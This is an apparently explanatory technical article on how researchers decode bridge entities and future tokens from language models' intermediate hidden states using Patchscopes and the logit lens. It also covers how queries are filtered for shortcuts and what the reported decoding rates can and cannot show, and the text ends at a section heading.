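# Reading latent multi-hop reasoning and future tokens from intermediate hidden states

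## What is claimed, and how a hidden state is turned into text

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model chains two or more facts without the intermediate fact appearing in the text. Given the words "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can write "Yoko Ono" straight away, although John Lennon, who connects the song to her, appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. A related question, raised by text that looks planned, is whether the model's computation already contains words that it will output only several steps later. In both cases, what researchers are looking for is missing from the text so far, so they look for it in the numbers that the model computes on the way to its output. One way is to copy some of those numbers into a second run of the model, on a different prompt, and read what the model then writes as a description of them. This procedure is simple,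 but it is much harder to determine what the resulting words are evidence of.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The models discussed here are autoregressive transformers. They take text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and output the probability that each token in their vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program uses these probabilities to choose a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again.

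The model internally represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, each vector has 4,096 entries. The model's layers update these vectors in sequence. GPT-J has 28 layers, and Llama 3 70B has 80. The vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called a hidden state, written $h_i^\ell$.

Each layer works by addition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the update, with normalisation left out, as

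$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention term (Attn) moves information between positions. The MLP term, a small neural network, processes each position separately, and much of the recall of stored facts seems to happen there.

Attention in these models lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, because the model's task is to predict what comes next. In the Imagine query, the hidden state at "performer" therefore cannot depend on which song the query names. The hidden state at "Imagine" can depend on the whole query up to that point, which is enough to work out John Lennon and, in principle, Yoko Ono too. But the model's answer comes from the hidden state at the final "is", so anything worked out at "Imagine" can influence the answer only if attention carries it to that position.

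### The bridge entity and the future token

A fact can be written as a triplet of an entity, a relation and another entity, such as (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, the source of the Imagine example, build a two-hop query by joining two triplets that share an entity:

$$(e_1, r_1, e_2), \quad (e_2, r_2, e_3).$$

Here $e_1$ is the starting entity (Imagine), $e_2$ the bridge entity (John Lennon) and $e_3$ the answer entity (Yoko Ono). The query names $e_1$ and both relations but not $e_2$. Biran and colleagues read hidden states at two positions, the last token of the starting entity and the last token of the whole prompt. They conclude, largely from what they could decode at each position, that models identify the bridge entity at the first position in early layers and find the answer at the second position in later layers.

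A correct answer would not be enough to support that account, because the model could have reached it by a shortcut that skips the bridge entity. It might have memorised an association between the song and Yoko Ono. It might also, as Biran and colleagues themselves point out, treat "the spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and go from $e_1$ to $e_3$ in one step.

The standard example for the future-token question comes from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023). GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At the word "in", the model has to output only "New", so the question is whether the hidden state there already contains enough to recover "York" and "City". In one test, the researchers move that hidden state into an unrelated prompt, such as "Tell me something about", and check whether the model outputs the city's name.

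Planning means representing a later token or goal in advance and letting it influence the tokens that come before it. Recovering "York" early would not be enough to show planning, because a model could carry information about "York" in advance without using it to choose "New".

### One insertion, step by step

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalized this kind of transplant. In a Patchscope, the experimenter inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt, called the decoding prompt, and reads the text generated from that point as a description of the hidden state. Four settings specify which vector is studied, and five more specify how it is read. The layer numbers below are only illustrative.

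| Symbol | Meaning | Imagine example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | Source prompt, the text under study | "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" |
| $i$ | Source position | Last token of "Imagine" |
| $\mathcal{M}$ | Source model | Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers |
| $\ell$ | Source layer | 8 |
| $T$ | Decoding prompt | Three entities with descriptions, then "x" |
| $i^*$ | Position of the placeholder | The "x" |
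| $f$ | Optional mapping applied to the vector | None |
| $\mathcal{M}^*$ | Decoding model | Llama 2 7B again |
| $\ell^*$ | Insertion layer | 4 |

The operation itself is one assignment, in which the bar marks a hidden state of the decoding run:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell).$$

Biran and colleagues use a decoding prompt that begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues in the same pattern with Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with just "x".

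1. Run the model on the source prompt and save the vector at "Imagine" after layer 8.
2. Apply the mapping $f$. When both runs use the same model, the vector usually goes in unchanged. When the decoding model is a different one, the experimenter needs a learned mapping, since the two models may differ in vector length and in how they arrange information within the vector.
3. Run the model on the decoding prompt up to layer 4. At this point the placeholder has an ordinary vector for the letter x in its context.
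4. Overwrite that vector with the saved one, continue through layers 5 to 32, and generate text.

The three worked examples make the model likely to continue with a name and a short description. If the inserted vector represents John Lennon, the output should be something like "John Lennon is an English musician", and the experimenter checks it for the name. The vector overwrites the hidden state of the letter x at only one layer. The letter x keeps its own hidden states at the layers below, and tokens generated later can still use them.

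Experimenters can extract different information from the same vector by changing the decoding prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a list of repetitions, such as "cat → cat" and "hello → hello", to find out which token a vector stands for, and "The largest city in x" to extract an attribute of a country. Since no one knows in advance which insertion layer will work, both groups try many. They count an item as decoded from a source layer if it appears for at least one insertion layer, which is a generous criterion.

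### Insertion at the last layer: the logit lens

An older readout, the logit lens, uses no decoding prompt at all. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and applies the model's own final step to it:

$$p_i^\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^\ell).$$

The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns a vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The result is the next-token prediction the model would make if the remaining layers left the hidden state unchanged.

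As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, the logit lens is a Patchscope with no mapping and with the insertion layer set to the last layer. No attention follows that layer to bring in information from other positions, and the only remaining step is multiplication by $W_U$. The wording of the decoding prompt therefore does not affect the predicted token. The tuned lens, a variant, keeps the same insertion layer and adds a trained linear mapping with an offset for each source layer.

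The logit lens can add little of its own, but it also misses a lot. It ranks single tokens, so a name that spans several tokens can show up only in part. It also assumes that vectors from intermediate layers have the same format as those from the final layer, which is often false for early layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared how well different readouts recovered the model's own next-token prediction, a known answer, from an intermediate hidden state. They tested four models with between 6 and 13 billion parameters. From layer 10 upwards, the repetition prompt did better than both the logit lens and the tuned lens. Below layer 10, it did about as well as the logit lens, and the tuned lens did slightly better.

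The gap is wider for two-hop queries. Using Patchscopes, Biran and colleagues often decode the bridge entity from early layers where it is not among the top tokens from vocabulary projection. They take this as a clear advantage of Patchscopes, on the view that the entity was already encoded and vocabulary projection did not reveal it. That may be right, but Patchscopes differs from vocabulary projection in running the vector through many more layers of a language model, and those layers can compute new information as well as uncover what was already there.

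### Decodable, present, used

When a Patchscope outputs "John Lennon", three different claims are on offer, in rising order of strength.

The weakest claim is that the bridge entity is *decodable*, meaning that the readout produces its name with this decoding prompt, this decoding model and some insertion layer. The output alone is almost enough to establish this. The only remaining check is whether the readout also produces the name when the inserted vector has nothing to do with Lennon.

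The claim that the entity was *present* means that the source computation had already worked out John Lennon at that position by that layer. To support this claim, the experimenter has to show that the decoding run did not work him out instead. If it did, the readout is a false positive, because it reports something the model had not worked out. A readout can also miss something the model had worked out, which is a false negative, so a failure to decode Lennon does not establish that he was absent.

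The strongest claim is that the entity was *used*, meaning that the model's answer depends on it. Evidence for this has to come from removing or replacing the Lennon information in the source run and checking whether "Yoko Ono" changes as predicted. Barez and colleagues note that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) classes lenses as observational for this reason and treats causal tests as separate work. Even causal tests are better at showing that information was used than at ruling it out, because an answer may survive the removal if the model had a second copy of the information or another route to the answer.

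Pal and colleagues correctly call their transplant a causal intervention, but it intervenes on the decoding run. It shows that the vector causes the decoder to write "New York City", but it doesn't show what the vector does in the original run.

Biran and colleagues argue that if the model can extract the entity from the hidden state in the decoding run, there is reason to think it can also do so while answering the query. This argument has some force because both runs use the same weights, but the number of layers left to process the vector can differ a lot. If the experimenter takes a vector from layer 20 of a 32-layer model and inserts it at layer 5, the vector passes through 27 more layers in the decoding run, 15 of them for the second time. The model may therefore be able to extract the entity in the decoding run but not in the source run, where only 12 layers remain.

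### What the decoding run can add

Ghandeharioun and colleagues state the basic limitation when they define the method. The computation after insertion "can augment the representation with additional information", so the resulting text may include information that was not stored in the vector. Moving the vector to a new prompt does prevent any further information from entering from the source prompt. They say a Patchscope reveals whether information "can be decoded from the patched representation via the post-patching computation", so it supports only the decodable claim.

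The limitation is often tolerable when the question is what a word or name refers to. Ghandeharioun and colleagues traced the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" through the layers of Vicuna 13B, a chat model. Vectors from the first two layers gave a description of Wales, layer 4 gave a royal title, and layer 6 gave Diana herself, with her dates and her marriage to Prince Charles. The decoder may well have filled in the dates from its own stored knowledge, but that hardly affects the finding, which is about the layer at which the vector identifies Diana.

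The decoder might itself supply the bridge entity that researchers are looking for in the hidden state. The readout can be "John Lennon" because the vector at "Imagine" already contains John Lennon, or because it contains only the song title and a trace of "performer of" and the layers after the insertion do the lookup. The output by itself therefore gives little reason to prefer one hypothesis over the other. The decoder has the fact it needs for this lookup, because it is the same model that produced the vector, and Biran and colleagues keep only queries whose first hop that model answers correctly on its own.

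The prompt "The largest city in x" is designed to make the decoder perform such a hop. When x is replaced with the vector for "States" from a sentence about the United States, the readout counts as correct if it names New York City. In GPT-J this succeeded for about 68% of country cases, averaged over source layers, in a test set limited to cases where GPT-J could complete the prompt correctly anyway. The vector only has to identify the country, since the decoder can then supply the city, so the result doesn't show that the model works out the largest city whenever a text mentions a country. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note in their appendix that successful extraction does not mean that the attribute is explicitly encoded. The Syria prompt is less exposed to this problem because it elicits a description of whatever the vector stands for and never mentions performers, though how often the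 decoder still makes the hop is an empirical question.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested the general worry in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They define privileged information as information that is available from a model's internal states but that prompting the model would not reveal. They took six relations of the kind used to evaluate Patchscopes, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and gave a model the source text and the question but no hidden state. In both models they tried, the text-only run scored higher than the Patchscope on all six. Correct answers on such items therefore cannot show that a Patchscope uses what the source model computed, though the result does not prove that it ignored that computation. Training the decoder has not settled the question either. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural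 Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews the newer methods, many of them trained, and still reports vague or hallucinated descriptions and an open debate over how much they convey beyond the input text.

Future tokens raise the same problem in a milder form. When Pal and colleagues test for "York", the decoding prompt already ends in "New", and a language model is fairly likely to follow "New" with "York" whatever vector is inserted. They therefore compare their readouts with a baseline that predicts each token from the previous one alone.

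## Choosing queries that need the unstated step

If a model can reach "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut, decoding "John Lennon" from the hidden state at "Imagine" is little evidence of how it got the answer. Lennon may well be represented there because of the song title alone, while the answer comes by another route. A shortcut therefore weakens only the claim that the model used the bridge entity, not the claims that the entity is decodable and present.

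Before reading any hidden states, researchers keep only queries that the model probably can't answer without the bridge entity. Their choice of queries also affects how good the model appears to be at two-hop reasoning. Estimates for a single model range from under 10% to over 80%.

### Ways around the bridge entity

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024; final version 2025) gives the most careful treatment of shortcuts. In its example, the model has to complete a sentence ending in "hosted in the country of" with the country that held the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could reach that answer without working out the year.

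The model could rely on having seen the starting entity and the answer together. Johansson is American, so a lot of training text presumably mentions her alongside the United States, and a model that has learned this association can output the country whatever the query says about the Olympics. The model could also ignore Johansson. After "hosted in the country of", the United States is a decent guess for anyone's birth year because it is a popular answer.

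Names in a query can also give the model a shortcut. If a query asks for the national anthem of the country where the University of Washington is located, "Washington" is a strong hint at "The Star-Spangled Banner". Even if the model does use the United States as an intermediate step, it can guess the country from the name, so this apparent two-hop query is hardly more than a one-hop query.

These opportunities are common. Yang and colleagues checked the queries of an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, against Dolma, a public training corpus. For 7,415 of the 8,693 queries (85%), the starting entity and the answer appeared together in at least one document. A correct answer to one of these queries could therefore come from a learned association between the two, although a shared document doesn't show that a model learned or used one.

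### Deleting part of the query

Biran and colleagues test for shortcuts by removing a piece of the query that the model should need. For the Imagine query, the procedure is:

1. Delete the starting entity and prompt the model with "The spouse of the performer is". If it still answers "Yoko Ono", she is just a popular answer to this kind of question, and the query goes.
2. Delete the first relation and prompt the model with "The spouse of Imagine is". If it answers "Yoko Ono", an association between the song and Ono may be enough, and the query goes.
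3. Keep the query only if the model gives "Yoko Ono" in neither case.

They run this separately for each model, taking the most probable token at every step. The filter removes only 10 to 14% of the 82,020 queries, leaving between 70,334 and 74,056. That percentage probably understates how often a correct answer comes from a shortcut, because a query that the model can't answer even in full will usually pass both tests.

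The second deletion can also wrongly discard or keep a query. Songs don't have spouses, so a model might interpret "The spouse of Imagine" as the spouse of the song's performer and reach Ono through Lennon. The filter would then discard a query that did need the bridge entity. An association might also be too weak to produce "Yoko Ono" from the truncated prompt but strong enough to decide the answer once "performer" is restored, and the filter would then keep the query. Yang and colleagues write that Biran and colleagues overlook associations between the starting entity and the answer. This is a bit harsh, since the second deletion is meant to catch exactly those associations, but it tests for them with a single odd prompt.

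### Searching the training text

Yang and colleagues instead look for the association at its source, in the text that models learn from. They built a dataset called SOCRATES as follows:

1. Choose pairs of relations whose single facts are well known but which people seldom write about in combination, such as a person's birth year and the winner of a Nobel Prize in that year. Drop cases where a simpler fact gives the same answer. The Johansson query fails here, because the Olympic host is also her home country.
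2. Where the bridge entity is a country, give two other models only the name of the person or university and have them guess the country. Drop the case if either is right. Natalie Portman, born in Israel, survives this step.
3. Search about 4.8 billion documents from public training corpora for every known name of the starting entity together with every known name of the answer. Keep the case only if no document contains both.

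The search cut about 100,000 candidates to about 32,000. Thinning out the queries with a year as bridge entity, which far outnumbered the rest, left 7,232. The Imagine query would almost certainly not be among them, since texts about the song often mention Ono. The search also largely addresses the concern that a model treats "the spouse of the performer of" as one relation, because the model would normally need texts that pair songs with their performers' spouses to memorise such a relation.

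The remaining filters depend on the model under test. Yang and colleagues adapt the deletion test and drop a query if the model gets the answer without the information about the starting entity. For example, one query is about the winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year Turid Balke was born (1921). The answer is Albert Einstein, but a model also wrote "Albert Einstein" when the prompt was just "In the year, the Nobel Prize in Physics was awarded to". They also drop cases where the model lists several candidate answers or writes the bridge entity before the answer, because reasoning written in the output is not latent.

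They then calculate what they call latent composability. Over the cases that remain, it is

$$\frac{\text{cases with both single facts and the two-hop query correct}}{\text{cases with both single facts correct}}.$$

The denominator matters because a model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" will usually fail the two-hop query, whether or not it can chain facts.

They tested 41 models from nine families. The two best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, differed enormously by type of bridge entity:

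| Bridge entity | Queries in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| University | 58 | too few cases | too few cases |
| City | 33 | too few cases | too few cases |
| All | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall rates are low mainly because 96% of the queries have a year as the unstated step. If most had a country instead, the same models would have looked like good latent reasoners, as Yang and colleagues point out. GPT-4o got 92.8% of all cases right when it could write out its reasoning, so it clearly had the facts.

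The high rate for countries could still come from associations that the search missed, since most of these models have private training data. Yang and colleagues checked this by repeating the search with Google and dropping any pair that appeared together on the web. Among the five models with enough cases left, composability fell by only about 3% of its value. Shortcuts do inflate composability overall, since the average was about three times as high on a matched dataset without the filters.

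The cleanest evidence that models can chain facts without a shortcut comes from a much weaker model, OLMo 7B. Its training data is public, in order, so researchers can check what it was trained on. Yang and colleagues found 110 cases where the model could recall both facts at some point in training, couldn't guess the answer, and had no training text containing the starting entity with the answer. It answered the two-hop query in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of those 13 it did so only after learning both single facts. The number is small, but the result is hard to explain without some kind of composition.

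Nobody knows why models do so much better on queries whose bridge entity is a country than on those where it is a year. Yang and colleagues speculate that models see more facts about countries in combination during training. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, they also decoded the bridge entity more often for country queries than for year queries. This fits the idea that answering depends on working out the bridge entity, but the Patchscopes prompt was designed to elicit descriptions of entities, so it may be worse at decoding years.

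### An earlier test of the two hops

Before SOCRATES, the same group looked for the hops inside the model instead of filtering for queries that need them. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

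For the first hop, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the log probability of the first token of Stevie Wonder's name as the recall score $R(h)$. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to something like "a plagiarist", and checked whether the original wording scored higher, which would happen half the time by chance. At the best layer, the original scored higher in 71%, 72% and 78% of cases for the three model sizes when they changed the song, and in 63%, 64% and 76% when they changed the relation. Changing the relation is the harder test, because "Superstition" alone might make Stevie Wonder's name more likely even if the model hasn't processed "the singer of".

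For the second hop, they moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the recall score,

$$\hat h = h + \alpha \nabla_h R(h),$$

and checked whether the model's output for the two-hop prompt became more similar to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". They measured similarity by the cross-entropy between the two output distributions, averaged over both directions, so the test doesn't depend on the model knowing the right answer. The outputs became more similar in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, again against 50% by chance. The first hop therefore improved with model size and the second did not.

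In the 7B model, both tests succeeded together for at most 46% of prompts, where chance would give 25%. Some types of query did much better, and in the 70B model 12 of the 52 types passed a threshold of 64%. According to the paper's abstract, the pathway is used for more than 80% of prompts of certain types, but 80% seems to be the threshold for each hop separately, which would give $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ for both hops together.

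The test gives some evidence that the bridge entity can influence the answer, but it is easy to read too much into these numbers. A case counts as a success if a tiny increase in recall moves the output in the right direction by any amount, even if the answer comes from a shortcut. Yang and colleagues say that the pathway they look for need not be the one that mainly determines the output. They also track one layer at a time, so they could miss hops that the model spreads over several layers.

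### Newer models

Studies from 2026 confirm that models can recall the individual facts and still fail multi-hop questions, although two-hop accuracy in these studies is often well above the overall SOCRATES rate. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only chains for which the model could answer a question about each fact separately. With reasoning switched off, open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. *Omanic* (2026) reports about 60% accuracy on multi-hop questions under direct prompting when the model had made no single-hop errors.

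The 8% and roughly 50% figures come from different datasets, so the rise shouldn't be read as progress by the models. Detkov and colleagues use 30 relations, while SOCRATES consists almost entirely of year queries. Detkov and colleagues also use a weaker shortcut filter. It drops a chain if two non-neighbouring entities are directly linked in Wikidata, but entities without such a link can still appear together in thousands of documents.

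Their most useful comparison is between facts in memory and facts in the prompt. When they put the facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, the same models answered 100% of two-hop questions and at least 94% of three-hop questions. These models can follow a chain silently, and the difficulty involves retrieving the facts from memory. Smaller models may be unable to follow a chain silently even when the prompt contains the facts. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, mostly scored near chance on a simple two-hop question about birth years with the facts in the prompt.

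Another way to exclude shortcuts is to train a model on invented facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that models fine-tuned this way recalled the single facts perfectly but scored at chance on two-hop questions unless they wrote out their reasoning. These models include GPT-4o, which does very well on SOCRATES country queries. So either pretraining stores facts in a form that is easier to chain, or fine-tuning damages them in some way. Yang and colleagues avoided fine-tuning partly because of such side effects.

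Open models are still unreliable at two-hop questions answered from memory, and they mostly fail at longer chains. None of these studies tested the newest closed models, which may do considerably better, so the reported rates are not an upper limit on what a language model can do without writing out the intermediate steps.

### Sorting the cases by what the model knows

Later studies keep the queries that the model fails and group queries by which questions it answers correctly. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use three groups. "Correct" means that the model answers the chained question and every single-fact question correctly. "Incorrect" means that it fails only the chained question. "Missing" means that it fails the chained question and at least one single-fact question. The table gives their counts for MQuAKE, a dataset with chains of two to four facts. The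 last column shows Correct as a share of Correct and Incorrect together.

| Model | Hops | Correct | Incorrect | Missing | Chained question right when all facts are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 298 | 562 | 44% |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 366 | 605 | 27% |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 178 | 460 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 420 | 301 | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 477 | 451 | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 397 | 168 | 41% |

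Llama 3 8B appears to answer 41% of four-hop questions, while the much larger models in *ImplicitHop* answer at most 12%. Llama 3 8B is very unlikely to be the better reasoner. The wording and scoring may differ, but the likelier explanation is that models can answer many MQuAKE questions without following the whole chain. Sorting cases by accuracy doesn't remove these shortcuts, so researchers still need the filters.

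In the Correct group, a readout can show at which layers and positions the bridge entity appears when the model answers correctly. Because every case in this group succeeded, the Incorrect group is a useful comparison for judging whether the bridge entity made the difference. If the bridge entity is just as easy to decode in the Incorrect group, then working it out isn't sufficient for a right answer, and Biran and colleagues do decode it in many such cases. If it is harder to decode, the first hop may have failed, although the readout could also have missed the entity.

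Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, show how an Incorrect case can arise even when the first hop succeeds. They trained small transformers on invented facts, some of which also appeared inside chained examples. The models learned to answer new chained queries if the second fact had appeared in chained examples during training, but failed if it had appeared only alone. In the failures, the lower layers still produced the bridge entity, but the upper layers had not learned to look up the second fact from it. Training the upper layers further on these single facts, with hidden states as input, improved results considerably. An eight-layer model trained on symbols is very different from Llama, but the result fits the speculation that country queries do well because country facts appear in combination in training data.

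The Missing group can serve as a check on the readout if the experimenter looks at which fact is missing. If the model lacks the fact that John Lennon performed "Imagine", a Patchscope should not find him at that position. If it does, either his name came from the decoding run, or the model has the fact but failed the single question because of its wording. If the model has the performer and lacks only the spouse, there is no reason to expect Lennon to be absent, so pooling the two kinds of case would make the check harder to interpret.

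None of the three groups covers cases where the model answers the chained question but fails one of the single facts, which is about the clearest behavioural sign of a shortcut. Liu and colleagues exclude such cases from their Correct group. Biran and colleagues check only the first fact and the chained query for theirs, so a model that answers "Yoko Ono" to the full query but gets "The spouse of John Lennon is" wrong would still count as correct in their data.

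## Decoding the bridge entity from a two-hop query

After filtering out most of the queries that a model can answer without the bridge entity, researchers can look for that entity, such as John Lennon, in the hidden states. Biran and colleagues did this for six models and included queries that the models answered incorrectly, so their results show how strongly finding the bridge entity is associated with a correct answer.

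### The queries and the models

Biran and colleagues built their 82,020 queries by starting from bridge entities with many statements in Wikidata. These entities are therefore well documented and mostly famous, so the models are likely to have learned the facts about them. The disadvantage is that a language model is fairly likely to mention a famous entity even when the hidden state contains nothing about it.

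Each model has two groups of cases, both drawn from the queries that passed the deletion test. In the correct group, the model gets the full query and the first hop right. In the incorrect group, it gets both single facts right but the full query wrong.

| Model | Released | Layers | Correct cases | Incorrect cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 32 | 388 | 351 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | 40 | 554 | 413 |
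| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 32 | 379 | 371 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 80 | 656 | 595 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 2023 | 32 | 173 | 202 |
| Pythia 12B | 2023 | 36 | 172 | 372 |

The groups are small compared with the 70,000 or more queries that passed the filter, partly because the researchers took at most 100 cases per type of bridge entity for the correct group and 50 for the incorrect group. If a type had fewer than 100 correct cases, they took them all. The mix of types can therefore differ between the groups. For example, if a model gets mostly country queries right, countries may make up a larger share of its correct group than of its incorrect group. This could affect the comparison because the readout may work better for some types than for others; Yang and colleagues decoded countries more often than years.

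All six models are weak by current standards. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, whose tests include Gemini 3 Pro, reports that newer models can chain two or even three steps without writing out their reasoning, so the percentages and layer numbers below may not carry over to them.

### The scoring rule

Biran and colleagues used the prompt with Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung from the original Patchscopes paper to read hidden states at the end of the starting entity ("Imagine") and at the last token of the query ("is"). For each case and position, they inserted the vector from every source layer at every layer of the decoding run and randomly sampled three texts per insertion. They counted an entity as encoded at a source layer if at least one of the texts from that layer was about it.

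Write $g_k(\ell, \ell^*)$ for the $k$-th text generated after moving the vector from source layer $\ell$ to insertion layer $\ell^*$. The rule for an entity $e$ is then

$$D_e(\ell) = \max_{\ell^*} \; \max_{k \in \{1,2,3\}} \mathbf{1}\big[\, g_k(\ell, \ell^*) \text{ is about } e \,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A case counts as a success if $D_e(\ell) = 1$ for any source layer, and the first decodable layer is the smallest $\ell$ for which this is true.

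For a model with 32 layers, this means $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ texts per position, and a single match is enough. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, which means $80 \times 80 \times 3 = 19{,}200$ texts. Its success rates are among the highest of the Llama models, but that may be partly because it gets more attempts. The researchers also used the default sampling settings of a standard software library, so the decoder doesn't always write its most probable token and will occasionally produce a name with a low probability. Some matches will therefore be due to chance, and we can't tell how many from the success rates alone.

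It is also unclear what counts as a match. The paper says only that one of the generations has to be "of" the bridge entity, without specifying whether the text must begin with John Lennon's name or can mention it anywhere. Suppose the decoder writes "Imagine is a song by John Lennon" for the Imagine query. The text describes the song, as expected for a vector taken from the word "Imagine", and Lennon appears only because the decoder itself associates him with the song. This text would pass only if the name can appear anywhere, in which case some of the reported successes could be descriptions of the starting entity.

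The same ambiguity can arise in newer work. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) uses a similar readout to search for the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that matter for bridge entities in multilingual queries. It describes its successful examples as ones where the bridge entity appears in the continuation. It also notes that words from the prompt's worked examples can leak into the output, and it ignores these words when counting successes. For the Syria prompt, such a leak would be a problem mainly if the bridge entity were one of the three entities in the prompt or something else it mentions, such as the Middle East.

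Biran and colleagues argue that their experiments generally give lower bounds because they are designed to pick up positive signals, so the approximations in the readout don't undermine the findings. That is reasonable for misses, but a lower bound also requires the successes to be genuine, and the scoring rule does little to ensure this. The percentages are a decent measure of how often the entity is decodable with this prompt, but they could be too low or too high as estimates of how often the model had worked out the entity.

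### The bridge entity at "Imagine"

The table gives the percentage of cases where the readout found each entity, with the mean first decodable layer in brackets. The mean covers only the cases where the readout succeeded.

| Model | Group | Bridge entity at end of starting entity | Bridge entity at last token | Answer entity at last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Correct | 56% (8.9) | 41% (15.3) | 73% (16.2) |
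| | Incorrect | 41% (9.1) | 36% (16.4) | 47% (17.5) |
| Llama 2 13B | Correct | 49% (7.7) | 34% (18.2) | 71% (16.9) |
| | Incorrect | 48% (7.4) | 37% (17.9) | 33% (16.9) |
| Llama 3 8B | Correct | 46% (8.9) | 37% (14.3) | 74% (13.5) |
| | Incorrect | 46% (11.9) | 25% (15.3) | 40% (17.2) |
| Llama 3 70B | Correct | 63% (27.1) | 46% (35.2) | 86% (30.7) |
| | Incorrect | 57% (29.2) | 46% (34.5) | 50% (35.9) |
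| Pythia 6.9B | Correct | 75% (5.4) | 75% (11.4) | 80% (14.1) |
| | Incorrect | 78% (4.9) | 67% (9.2) | 65% (13.6) |
| Pythia 12B | Correct | 73% (5.0) | 66% (12.2) | 77% (13.5) |
| | Incorrect | 61% (6.3) | 42% (12.9) | 52% (17.2) |

At the last token of the starting entity, the readout produced the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases. The first layer where this worked was, on average, between 14 and 37% of the way through the model. Biran and colleagues conclude that models work out the bridge entity early, and that the early layers must therefore store the knowledge needed for the first hop. The second conclusion depends on the first, because if the decoder looked up the bridge entity itself, the knowledge about the performer could be in any of the layers that processed the vector after the insertion.

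For Llama 2 13B, the researchers also show which combinations of source layer and insertion layer succeeded. The successes form two clusters, one of vectors from early source layers and one of vectors from later source layers. The later vectors succeed almost only when inserted after the final layer, where the readout is roughly the logit lens. So the readout finds the bridge entity in later layers too, but in a different form. Late layers mostly prepare the next token, and the text after "the performer of Imagine" could well continue with the performer's name, so the second cluster may partly reflect a prediction that the name comes next. This is speculative, but it would explain why the name shows up when the vector goes straight to the output and is lost when further layers process it.

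The comparison between correct and incorrect cases gives less support to the idea that decoding the bridge entity explains the answers. In Llama 3 8B, the readout found the bridge entity in 46% of both groups (46.4% of correct cases and 46.9% of incorrect ones, in a version of the paper by Biran and colleagues that gives one decimal place). The figures for correct and incorrect cases are 49% and 48% in Llama 2 13B, and 75% and 78% in Pythia 6.9B. With groups of this size, a difference of less than about 6 to 9 percentage points could plausibly be due to chance, so these three models show no reliable difference in either direction. The difference is clear in Llama 2 7B (15 points) and Pythia 12B (12 points), and borderline in Llama 3 70B (6 points).

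Biran and colleagues acknowledge that the success rate for incorrect cases is surprisingly high. They attribute this to the model often completing the first hop and then failing at the second, which would explain why the rates are similar in the two groups. But the rates would also be similar if the decoder did the first hop, since the model can identify who performed "Imagine" in both groups and could supply Lennon's name about equally often. This comparison therefore can't show which explanation is right.

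Comparing models also shows that a high decoding rate for the bridge entity is not a sign that a model is good at chaining facts. The two Pythia models seem to be the worst of the six at two-hop queries, since they have the fewest correct cases (173 and 172) even though the selection allowed up to 100 per type of bridge entity. Yet they have the highest decoding rates in every column and group except one, where Llama 3 70B has a rate of 46% and Pythia 12B has 42%. This could be partly because a weak model's correct cases mostly involve famous facts, which makes them easier to decode.

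### The two entities at the last token

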